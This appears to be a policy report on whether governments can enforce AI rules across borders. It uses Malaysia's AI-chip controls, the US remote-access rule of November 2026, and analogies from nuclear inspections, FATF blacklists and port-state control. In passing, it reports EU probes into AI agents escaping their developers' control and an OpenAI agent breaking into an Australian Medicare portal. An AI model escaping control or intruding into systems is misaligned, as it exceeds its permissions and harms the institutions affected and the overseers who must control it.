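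Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Its unnamed sources suggested that investigators could treat the escapes as failures of risk assessment, which might avoid the research exemption. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Proceedings could anger Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November civil society groups were still urging European leaders to support full enforcement, which suggests that the groups did not assume it would happen.

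American developers have fewer binding duties at home. California's Senate Bill 53 addresses catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Illinois has a law on auditing developers. Courts can enforce both laws, unlike the White House accord. But California can fine a company no more than $1 million per violation, a small sum for a frontier developer.

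China has binding rules and a state that can enforce them. Since August 2023, companies whose public AI services could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators have made companies withdraw services that did not comply. But much of this enforcement concerns what chatbots may say, and the 2023 rules exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. The rules therefore might not cover an accident inside a laboratory, and the EU's might not either. Outsiders would also have trouble learning about such an accident, because a dangerous training run releases no gas that a monitoring station in South Korea could detect.

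### Could a developer leave the United States?

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a frontier developer probably could not move abroad, though governments often worry that strict rules will drive companies to more permissive countries. To escape American control, the developer would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, and Redwood Research thinks the president could block most of this without asking Congress.

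The Export Administration Regulations already cover advanced AI chips, and shipping a company's own chips abroad counts as an export. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze assets and block transactions that involve foreign interests if he declares an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. Violating either can lead to prison. A frontier developer could hardly move its chips in secret, because it would need to move millions, while smugglers often move batches of a few thousand. A company that left its chips behind would struggle to replace them, because Washington could threaten to deny American equipment and software to any manufacturer that supplied it. Banks that do business in the United States would also avoid the company.

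The legal case is weaker for a model than for a chip. The emergency powers act exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. It is unclear whether a model's files qualify. The Supreme Court has also ruled against tariffs that Trump imposed under the same act. Redwood Research replies that tariffs are taxes, unlike a ban on transactions. That is reasonable, but it does not settle whether the exemption covers a model's files.

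The administration may not be willing to stop a leading AI developer from moving abroad, since it has allowed sales of advanced chips to China and encouraged American companies to build in the Gulf. Redwood Research answers that chip sales bring profits to American firms, whereas letting a leading developer leave would give up both the profits and the country's lead. That is probably right about a sudden departure, which would draw weeks of prominent news coverage. A gradual one is harder to prevent. Engineers can resign and join a foreign company, and most of the AI chips that will be in use a few years from now have not been installed yet. If a growing share of them goes abroad, a developer could shift its work there without announcing a move.

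A company could move its headquarters to Europe and keep renting American data centres. It might escape some American rules, but the US government could still cut off its compute.

If Redwood Research is right, the United States can regulate developers more strictly without losing them, and can give little weight to their threats to leave. But keeping a company in the country does not make it safe. The president can stop companies from leaving in order to preserve an American lead, while relying on a voluntary accord for safety. He could also use this power against a company that wanted to leave because the government had become abusive.

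Developers can also benefit from lighter rules without relocating. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that companies can sell the same model everywhere but give regulators full safety documents only where the law demands them. Others reply that the EU's code of practice asks for safety measures in the model itself, which would be expensive to build for just one market. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) describes the resulting dilemma for governments, in which companies can exploit differences between countries' rules, but the market fragments if each country insists on its own. He expects groups of like-minded countries to harmonise their rules, though rivalry will make this difficult.

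### Where the computers are

The current distribution of computing power supports Redwood Research's argument. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025 and the EU less than 5 per cent. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one cluster in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic.

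They also built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries and found that speed matters most. Each year of delay costs an American site about $550 million of its roughly $10 billion lifetime value, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. A typical project takes about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. At the American rate, the extra year and a half in Germany would cost over $800 million. A country with lax AI rules but slow grid connections would therefore attract few developers. The estimates rest mostly on public data, and 100 megawatts is no longer large enough for frontier training, but a delay would cost the largest projects even more.

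The UAE is the obvious candidate for a haven because it builds quickly and has few binding rules, but it is within range of Iranian weapons. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), which comes from a project with funding from Google's charitable arm. The strikes cut power and set off sprinklers that flooded some of the equipment. Iran's armed forces have since threatened OpenAI's planned site in the UAE. One estimate put the price of $100 million of war insurance in the Gulf at $5 million, nineteen times the price before the fighting. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a long war would move the UAE from first to sixth in their ranking.

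Drones are the most visible risk, but a host government could also do lasting damage. Brookings warns that local law may allow it to demand data or changes to a company's operations, and spies or dishonest employees could steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. A thief could then run the model without its developer's safeguards, so theft could lead to misuse as well as commercial loss. Once a company has spent billions of dollars on a site, the host can also use it as leverage in an unrelated dispute. These risks make a haven less attractive to a developer that wants to escape government control. In the UAE, such a developer would have to satisfy its hosts and would still depend on Washington for chips.

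## Can one state enforce its AI controls inside another?

The United States can set conditions for data centres that its officials have no right to enter, because the most powerful AI chips depend on American technology and Washington can cut off the supply. Malaysia is a good test of how well this works because it has a functioning government and customs service, and a fast-growing data-centre industry with many Chinese customers.

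Chinese companies have been unable to buy the most advanced chips directly since 2022, so many have rented computing time abroad. By the mid-2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Industry estimates in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* suggest that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Renting needs different controls from smuggling, because the chips stay in Malaysia and an engineer in Shanghai can use them remotely, which leaves no shipment to China for customs officers to stop.

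### Chips that left Malaysia

Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act of 2010 closed the gap in export law that A. Q. Khan's network had used. Under American pressure, the trade ministry used the act's catch-all provision to require a permit, from 14 July 2025, for any export, transit or transshipment of US-origin high-performance AI chips, according to Mondaq's *Post-Recission*.

Customs officers have since stopped some shipments. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers containing advanced AI chips in the free-trade zone of the country's main airport. On 15 October they found another 30 there, worth about 50 million ringgit ($12.2 million) and declared as electrical components. The Associated Press (2026) reports that officials believe a single syndicate was behind both shipments and several other attempts. The October servers were in transit between two Asian countries, which officials did not name.

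These seizures show that officers enforce the permit rule, but not how many shipments they miss. At least one rack of servers seems to have got through. On 30 November the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had used serial numbers to trace a rack in a Shanghai data centre to a Malaysian customer, who had received it in late 2025. The rack held 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from China. Gigabyte said it had obtained every export permit it needed and signed agreements barring resale to restricted destinations, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*. It has asked the customer, whom it did not name, to explain. Malaysia's permit rule was already in force when the rack arrived, so anyone who sent it on without a permit broke Malaysian law as well.

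The Rakyat Post adds that financing documents linked the rack to a facility associated with a former executive of Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the company says it takes American export law extremely seriously and welcomes scrutiny. On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on its trade blacklist. It cited a significant risk, a much lower standard than proof, that the three listed under Malaysia were involved in diversion.

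Malaysia's response changed within a fortnight. On 12 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. The next day the ministry clarified that it had not cleared the company. After the blacklisting, it had data-centre operators instructed not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven entities, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). However, the ministry said that only two of the three supposedly Malaysian entities were Malaysian.

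### What Malaysian law covers

The Rakyat Post also writes that the government admits it lacks specific laws against re-exporting chips. That is hard to reconcile with the seizures, or with the ministry's 13 November statement that it was checking whether any re-exports had been "in accordance with the law". The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, has also cited the Strategic Trade Act and the chip permits. In reporting his remarks, the Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) dates the permits to July 2026, but they began a year earlier.

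The confusion may come from Johari's remark on 12 November that he could not see which law the government would use to investigate a company that bought chips for its own use in Malaysian data centres. He was talking about chips that stay in Malaysia. The country controls chips leaving its territory, but it does not require a licence to import them or require data centres to disclose who uses them.

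This makes the exit permit hard to enforce, because nobody can notice that a rack has gone missing if nobody recorded its arrival. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told Parliament on 1 December, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He asked the United States for a list of buyers. His ministry plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of chips they import that are under American controls. A separate bill on data centres should reach Parliament in 2027.

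By the definition used for Sudan, Australia and the UAE, Malaysia was therefore weakly governed for rented compute, because it had no law on renting it. It was not weakly governed for smuggled chips, because it did have a law on those, though too little information.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, released an interim rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". It took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

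Sellers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS decides case by case, considering how effective the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates (National Law Review, 2026). If the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, the seller needs no licence but must report each month what it shipped and to whom. The rules for the UAE are looser. Transactions between approved companies there need no licence (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026), and BIS will normally grant licences for other transactions (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026).

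The rule also creates a worldwide end-use control, which depends on what the chips are for and who will use them. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies from Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. A company counts as being from one of these places if its headquarters or ultimate parent is there. BIS adds together the performance of data centres that work as a single pool. It also counts customers from elsewhere who train models for a Chinese company.

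Some duties arise only after installation. Suppose a data centre in Johor buys chips for local banks and two years later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the duty falls on whoever has the hardware, including an operator who had no part in importing it. Sellers must warn their buyers about this. Data centres already serving such customers on a large scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

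Enforcement depends mainly on know-your-customer checks. A seller must obtain and keep information about how the data centre screens its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. Lawyers disagree about what follows if the data centre will not or cannot supply enough information, but on either reading below, the seller can no longer protect itself by not asking. According to Holland & Knight and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS will presume that the seller knew of a forbidden use. The National Law Review describes the missing information as a red flag that the seller has to resolve before shipping.

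It is uncertain whether BIS has the power to do all this. It used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. In May 2025 it warned only that training models for Chinese companies could be a sign of a forbidden military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS supported a bill that would extend its authority to remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. WilmerHale takes BIS's support for the bill as a sign that the agency thought it needed a new statute.

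BIS now says that since 2023 its rules have covered chips in a third country if a Chinese company bought them or remotely uses more than half of the data centre's computing power. It has told companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Many had read the old rules differently, partly because of BIS's own advice.

### How much computing power is twelve million units?

The unit is total processing performance, or TPP. It is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* implies the same figure by equating 790 million units with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The threshold is then

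12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a rounder 750. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from each other, so it is reasonable to assume that they do 40 per cent of what they could. There are about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, and 750 chips would therefore perform

750 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 9.3 × 10²⁴

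operations a year, or roughly 10²⁵. The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025.

| Training run | Operations | Time on 750 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10²⁵ | About 1 year |
| GPT-4 | About 2 × 10²⁵ | About 2 years |
| Californian and South Korean thresholds | 10²⁶ | About 11 years |
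| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | About 50 years |

A Chinese company that stayed below the threshold could not train a leading model on its rented chips. It could rent more chips in unconnected data centres, but a single training run needs its chips to work closely together. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. More companies will probably reach it than would have reached the limit in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and nobody enforced. That rule's low-volume exception would have let a buyer receive 26.9 million units a year, according to BIS, or about 1,700 H100 chips.

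The threshold looks much higher to someone worried about misuse. In a little over a year, 750 chips could train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. They could also run or adapt a model that someone else had trained. And because training methods keep improving, the same number of operations will produce a more capable model in 2028 than it does now.

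### Who would notice a breach?

In 2024, BIS had fewer than 600 employees to control exports of everything from machine tools to missile parts, and only about a dozen export control officers posted abroad. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data-centre projects. An officer who spent a week inspecting each one would need more than two years, and many tenants would have changed by then. The host government would also have to agree to the visits.

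An inspection might not reveal much. A cluster of 750 H100 chips uses about one megawatt, less than a thousandth of Malaysia's data-centre capacity, so it could be hard to find. Inspectors also can't tell who is using servers by looking at them. Chips that reported their location could show that a rack had moved to Shanghai, but not that someone in Shanghai was renting a rack in Malaysia.

BIS therefore has to rely on companies to check their own customers, and a seller that asks too many questions may lose a sale. Before the rule, Nvidia required its cloud partners to provide some customer information and to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services, according to The Straits Times. That cap is just below the level at which BIS says a Chinese company becomes the main remote user. At a 100-megawatt data centre full of H100 chips, 49 per cent would be around 35,000 chips, or some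 46 times the new threshold.

Even an honest data centre operator may not know who ultimately uses the computers it houses. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that companies which provide only the building, power and cooling may have little idea, and that confidentiality agreements bind most operators. A chip may pass from its designer to a server maker, a data centre, a tenant and that tenant's customer. If each of these five reports accurately nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the seller gets fully accurate information only 59 per cent of the time.

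The threat of blacklisting gives some of these companies a strong reason to be careful. An operator has a financial reason to obey when

pL > G

where p is the chance that BIS discovers a breach, L is what the operator would then lose, and G is the profit from the breach. The market value of YTL Power, whose parent company is one of Nvidia's Malaysian partners, fell by 5.5 billion ringgit in the week of 10 November as investors wondered how much business it did with Megaspeed. YTL denies a newspaper's allegation that it helped to transfer chips to China. If a blacklisting cost as much as that week of suspicion did, a 1 per cent chance of discovery would be worth 55 million ringgit to the company, slightly more than the entire October shipment. A firm that someone set up to receive a single delivery has almost nothing to lose, so even a high chance of discovery may not deter it.

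The rule is therefore better suited to controlling rental than smuggling. A large cloud company needs new chips every year, has to reassure its lenders, and cannot disappear as easily as a smuggler. Stopping smugglers still depends on customs officers who know what to look for.

The governments could help each other more than they have. Singapore said on 12 November that it had "received limited information or assistance" from American officials when it investigated Megaspeed and other companies in 2025. Malaysia's request for a list of importers suggests that it has had the same trouble. BIS may not have had a complete list either, because until November chips could generally go to Malaysia without an American licence. It will soon have much of that list, since licence applications and monthly reports name the companies involved. If BIS shared those names, Malaysian officers could visit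 the buildings and check whether the chips were still there, which neither government can easily do alone.

### What Malaysia pays, and whether it agreed

Data-centre and cloud projects made up 35 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. Bankers told The Straits Times that lenders had suspended about half of all financing deals for planned data centres, and that delays could last six months. Two operators put stock-market listings on hold. Nvidia has reportedly asked its manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to Malaysia and three of its neighbours.

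The national cost may still be modest. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower in its worst case, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That case assumes that data centres suffer six months of disruption and developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. Malaysia's economy grew 5.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. The losses would be concentrated in Johor, which has about 60 per cent of the country's data centres. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, also sees an opportunity for Malaysia to attract investors who want a place with a good record on controls.

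Malaysia's ministers have openly accepted the rule. On 18 November Johari said that operators unwilling to follow American rules should not operate in Malaysia. His deputy, Sim Tze Tzin, later said the government had told operators with the relevant chips to comply. But the United States had made it hard to refuse. Malaysian data centres cannot buy an equivalent chip elsewhere, and the Commerce Department has said it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*.

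Some Malaysian politicians object to this. Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States has an article on aligning the two countries' export controls. Wan Ahmad Fayhsal Wan Ahmad Kamal, an opposition member of parliament, asked whether the agreement would require Malaysia to impose sanctions on China, its largest trading partner, if Washington did. China accounted for 17.7 per cent of Malaysia's trade in 2025. In Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, Sim promises an independent review under Malaysian law, based on the available evidence.

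That review matters because Malaysia has enforced an American blacklist without first establishing the facts for itself. Six days before the listing, Johari told Malaysiakini that he had seen no documents showing that data-centre tenants had traded chips, and that the government could not simply accuse them (*Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*). After the listing, operators had to avoid the companies anyway. A listed company can ask American officials to reconsider, but the 2018 act behind the controls exempts most of their decisions from ordinary judicial review. Malaysian voters can remove Johari, but not the people who wrote the list. The arrangement extends American enforcement capacity into Malaysia without the courts and elections that are supposed to limit it, much as a financial blacklist can.

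Refusing to cooperate would not have restored much control to Malaysia, though, because the government did not know who was importing the chips. Partly because of American pressure, it now plans a disclosure law that would give Malaysian officials and courts some of the information they need to reach their own conclusions.

### Denying compute to rivals

The rule would do little to make AI developers safer even if everyone obeyed it. Holland & Knight quotes its purpose as keeping certain foreign actors from using American computing power to threaten national security. A licence depends mainly on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters. Only the exemption for recommendation systems depends on what the computers are doing.

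An American developer could therefore train a dangerous model in Johor without a licence, as long as its supplier filed the monthly reports, while a Chinese company would need a licence to train even a harmless translation model above the threshold. The OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian Medicare portal would not have violated the rule, wherever its chips were. BIS also used the rule to abolish the AI Diffusion Rule's control on exporting the weights of advanced models. Nobody had enforced that control, but it did cover what happens to a model after training.

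The United States also does not consistently deny China computing power. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed export policy for certain semiconductors in January, and A&O Shearman reports that BIS now considers sales of some less powerful chips to China case by case.

Slowing Chinese developers might still reduce danger if they would otherwise train powerful models carelessly. But some of them would move to Chinese chips in Chinese data centres, where no American supplier could ask who the customer was. David Black, who runs a research firm in the region, warns that a complete ban on chip exports would also push America's partners towards Beijing.

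The United States could use the same procedures for safety if it changed the licence conditions. A licence for a large cluster could require the operator to report serious incidents or to admit an independent evaluator before a long training run. BIS would need staff who can judge both AI evaluations and shipping manifests. American companies would also have to accept the conditions, since exempting them would leave out most of the world's frontier developers.

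## What has made weak jurisdictions enforce rules in other fields?

Malaysia follows American rules on AI chips because its data centres cannot buy equivalent chips elsewhere. Few cross-border rules have been backed by such strong leverage. In other fields, governments have asked states to report on their own laws, sent in foreign inspectors, warned banks about badly run countries and held ships in port. Some of these methods are much better at getting laws passed than at getting them applied.

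### Resolution 1540

Security Council Resolution 1540, which followed the exposure of the A. Q. Khan network in 2004, obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the materials for them, from private groups. States must make trafficking in them a crime, guard dangerous materials and control exports. The resolution also covers brokers and goods in transit, which an article from the Arms Control Association describes as the means buyers actually use to try to get sensitive parts. The article gives the example of Asher Karni, an Israeli who allegedly re-exported American-made electronic switches, which can trigger nuclear weapons, from South Africa to Pakistan.

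The resolution provides for no inspections and sets no penalty for a state that does nothing. A Security Council committee reads reports that governments write about themselves, and its experts record each country's laws in a standard grid. The grid shows whether a country has an export law, but not whether its customs officers open containers. By 2016, 176 of the 193 members of the United Nations had submitted a first report, which had been due in October 2004. The fact that no private group has exploded a nuclear weapon since 2004 is not evidence that the resolution works, because none had done so before then either.

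Many states probably lack the means to comply with the resolution. Turpen, writing for the Stimson Center, a security think tank in Washington, calls it a sweeping mandate without funding. The Stanley Center's *Southern Flows* finds that most countries lack the capacity to carry it out in full.

The United Arab Emirates and Malaysia were slow to comply even though both had money and working customs services, so capacity is only part of the explanation. The Emirates passed an export-control law in August 2007, six months after the United States proposed stricter licensing for countries that let sensitive goods slip through. Malaysia passed its law in April 2010, a week before its prime minister attended President Obama's summit on nuclear security. The timing suggests that both could have acted earlier, and that trade and diplomatic pressure led them to act when the resolution alone had not.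 Such pressure would achieve less in a country with no laboratory to test a suspicious shipment.

### Nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends its own inspectors into other countries' nuclear plants. Under the standard safeguards agreement, a government declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then check these accounts with samples, seals and cameras. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a bomb, so its inspectors know how small a loss they must detect. If the agency's board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the state to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

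Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited the Iraqi site at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists worked on uranium enrichment in buildings the inspectors never saw. The agency therefore introduced the Additional Protocol in 1997, a voluntary agreement under which a state declares much more, including research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. The protocol also lets inspectors visit other places at short notice and take swabs, which can pick up traces of enriched uranium years later.

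South Korea is a good example of the protocol working. Before its protocol took effect in February 2004, it had refused to let the agency take samples at a laser laboratory. That August, the government told the agency that scientists there had enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77 per cent. The quantity was far too small for a weapon, but it had gone undetected for four years under the old rules. South Korea also had strong reasons to be honest once inspectors could take swabs, since it imported its reactor fuel and relied on American protection. The board expressed serious concern but did not send the case to the Security Council.

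Iran either had less to lose or was willing to lose more. It applied the protocol voluntarily from late 2003 but stopped in 2006, when the board reported it to the Security Council. It resumed in 2016 under a nuclear agreement with six powers. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol again in February 2021. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, not far below weapons grade. The board declared Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June, and Israel attacked the next day. Iran suspended cooperation in July, after which inspectors could not establish where the uranium was.

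For most of that time the agency knew fairly accurately how much enriched uranium Iran's declared plants had produced. Sanctions badly damaged Iran's economy but did not make its government stop enriching, and better inspection would not have done so either.

### Financial blacklists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, cannot inspect a bank or fine a government. Teams of foreign experts review each country about once a decade, first reading its laws and then visiting. They also grade it on 11 outcomes meant to measure whether the laws work (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025). Countries with serious gaps go on one of two public lists, a grey list for those that have promised improvements and a blacklist for the worst cases. FATF has called for full financial countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea, so the penalty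 for other listed countries depends on how banks and investors choose to respond.

The political scientist Julia Morse argues that this is often enough. According to *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), foreign banks take a listing as a sign that a country is risky and move money away, and more governments then criminalize terrorist financing. Morse (2022), in *The Bankers' Blacklist*, adds that banks inside the listed country find it harder to do business abroad, so they lobby their own politicians for the laws that FATF wants. This avoids the weakness of Resolution 1540 because it gives banks with political influence a commercial interest in compliance.

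Researchers dispute how much financial damage a FATF listing does. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, report that the effect on banks came from a sample of ten countries and disappeared when they included the rest. A fuller record of listings shows no significant link between a listing and cross-border bank liabilities, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. But records of payments between banks show up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad after a country is put on a grey list. Both results could be true if banks drop many small customers and keep the large ones. Banks can also buy detailed information about individual customers from specialist firms, and a list of countries adds little to that.

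A finance minister who expects a FATF listing to be ruinous may change the law whether or not she is right. That would explain why nearly every government has committed to FATF's standards even though it is hard to find measurable harm from being listed. But the threat could lose its force if ministers eventually notice how little happens to neighbours that are listed.

### Asking for an anonymous company

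States have found it easier to pass laws against money laundering than to enforce them. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) reports that 96 per cent of states comply or largely comply with the requirement to make money laundering a crime, yet leaked documents have repeatedly exposed banks and law firms that ignored the rules. These leaks cover only firms whose documents were stolen, so they don't show how common violations are.

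A shell company is a company with no real business that can still own property and hold a bank account. FATF requires states to make sure that the authorities can find out who really owns one. In practice, this depends on know-your-customer checks by the firms that set companies up. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested these rules directly in *Global Shell Games*.

The researchers invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 such firms in 182 countries. Each email asked the firm to set up a company, explained that the client wanted confidentiality and lower taxes, and asked which documents the firm required. A firm complied fully if it demanded a certified copy of an identity document with a photograph. Of the firms that replied, 48 per cent asked for less than that, and 22 per cent asked for no identification.

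If a share p of approaches leads to an offer with no questions asked, a customer needs 1/p approaches on average to get one. Findley and colleagues call this average the "Dodgy Shopping Count".

| Firms in | Approaches needed for one anonymous offer | Share of approaches that led to one |
|---|---|---|
| Small tax havens | 25.2 | 4.0% |
| Developing countries | 12 | 8.3% |
| Rich countries | 7.8 | 12.8% |

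A later paper by the same team puts the figure for rich countries at about 10, which does not change the order. Firms in Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas never offered an anonymous company. Britain, Australia, Canada and the United States ranked near the bottom. More than 40 per cent of the American firms that answered asked for no documents, and only ten replies from the main American sample met the full standard.

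About half of the emails to firms outside the United States went unanswered, as did 77 per cent of those to firms inside it. Some of these firms could have been refusing suspicious clients by not replying. To check, the researchers sent the silent firms a harmless note asking only whether they were still taking customers. More than nine in ten ignored that too, so most of them probably hadn't ignored the first email out of suspicion.

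The ranking of poor and rich countries is less secure than the result for tax havens. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, studied 1,639 firms in 176 countries. Among the firms that replied, 36 per cent in tax havens fell short of the full standard, compared with 51 per cent in rich countries and 56 per cent in developing ones. FATF's grades for countries on the company ownership rule explained less than 4 per cent of the variation in behaviour between firms, and its grades on two related rules explained almost none.

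Findley and colleagues conclude that rich countries were unwilling, not unable, to enforce the rule, since much poorer countries did at least as well on the study's measure. Small tax havens had more to fear from a blacklist because they depend on income from selling companies and have little political weight, so being listed could cost them a large part of that income. Several places with near-perfect records also license the firms that set up companies, which the United States did not do. The experiment randomly assigned emails but not countries, so it does not prove that fear of a blacklist caused the difference.

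Some emails mentioned the rules or the penalties for breaking them. Among American firms, mentioning the national tax authority cut anonymous offers from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent of approaches. Mentioning FATF's penalties made no significant difference among firms elsewhere. Firms understandably worry more about an office that can audit them than about FATF.

The researchers repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new laws. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) found that anonymous offers had risen from 8.7 to 10 per cent of approaches and that full compliance had fallen from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. The two rounds used different pools of firms, so the apparent decline may not be real, but there is no sign of improvement. In the meantime, Britain had opened a public register of company owners but did not check the entries, and one owner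 gave his name as Jesus Christ and his country of residence as Heaven. The United States passed a law in 2021 that made companies report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the country.

In June 2025 FATF put the British Virgin Islands on its grey list for the first time, according to Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags*. FATF has never listed the United States, although American firms did much worse in the first experiment than firms in the British Virgin Islands.

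### Ships and the ports that inspect them

A merchant ship is subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies, and its owner can choose almost any flag. Some countries sell registrations and hardly supervise the ships. Port-state control compensates for this by letting the countries where ships dock inspect them. A ship that wants to unload in Rotterdam has to satisfy Dutch inspectors that its lifeboats are adequate, even if the country that registered it doesn't check them.

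In 1982 fourteen European maritime authorities each agreed, in the Paris Memorandum, to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at their ports every year. If each chose its ships independently, a ship that visited four of these countries would have about a 68 per cent chance of at least one inspection (1 − 0.75⁴). Since 2011 a shared database has scored every ship's risk by its age, type, flag and record, and inspectors examine the riskiest about twice a year.

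An inspector who finds a serious defect can hold the ship until the owner repairs it, and the delay can cost the owner tens of thousands of dollars a day in lost earnings. Ships that inspectors detain repeatedly can lose access to every port in the region. The members also publish white, grey and black lists of flags. Ships under a badly rated flag face more inspections, so careful owners have a reason to leave it, and the flag state loses their fees when they do.

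Inspectors detained ships in 9 to 10 per cent of inspections in 2000, but in only 3 to 4 per cent in 2010. Port-state control probably deserves part of the credit, but stricter rules on tankers and the scrapping of old ships would also have lowered the rate. The fall is still impressive because the members had become better at picking out bad ships to inspect, which should have raised the rate. Unlike a FATF grade, a detention record also comes from directly inspecting the source of the risk, in this case the ship.

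A short inspection can miss serious defects. The Maltese-flagged tanker Erika broke in two off Brittany in December 1999, although port inspectors had examined it several times in the years before. The worst corrosion was inside tanks that they did not normally enter. Owners can also move to another flag when theirs gets a bad reputation. When Cambodia stopped registering foreign ships in 2015, after years on the blacklist, the owners only had to find another registry.

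The system works only on ships that need to use the ports. Since 2022, hundreds of ageing tankers have carried Russian oil to India and China. Many are registered in countries that barely supervise them, and some sail under false flags. They pass European coasts but don't call at European ports, so inspectors there have no routine opportunity to board them.

### Certifying countries for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would work much like FATF and the international bodies for shipping and aviation. It would certify countries, not companies, by checking whether each country's oversight of AI met an agreed minimum. Certified countries could ban imports of goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. If both measures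 were also conditions of certification, a country that kept up this trade with an uncertified country would lose its own certificate, which would give every member a reason to enforce the restrictions.

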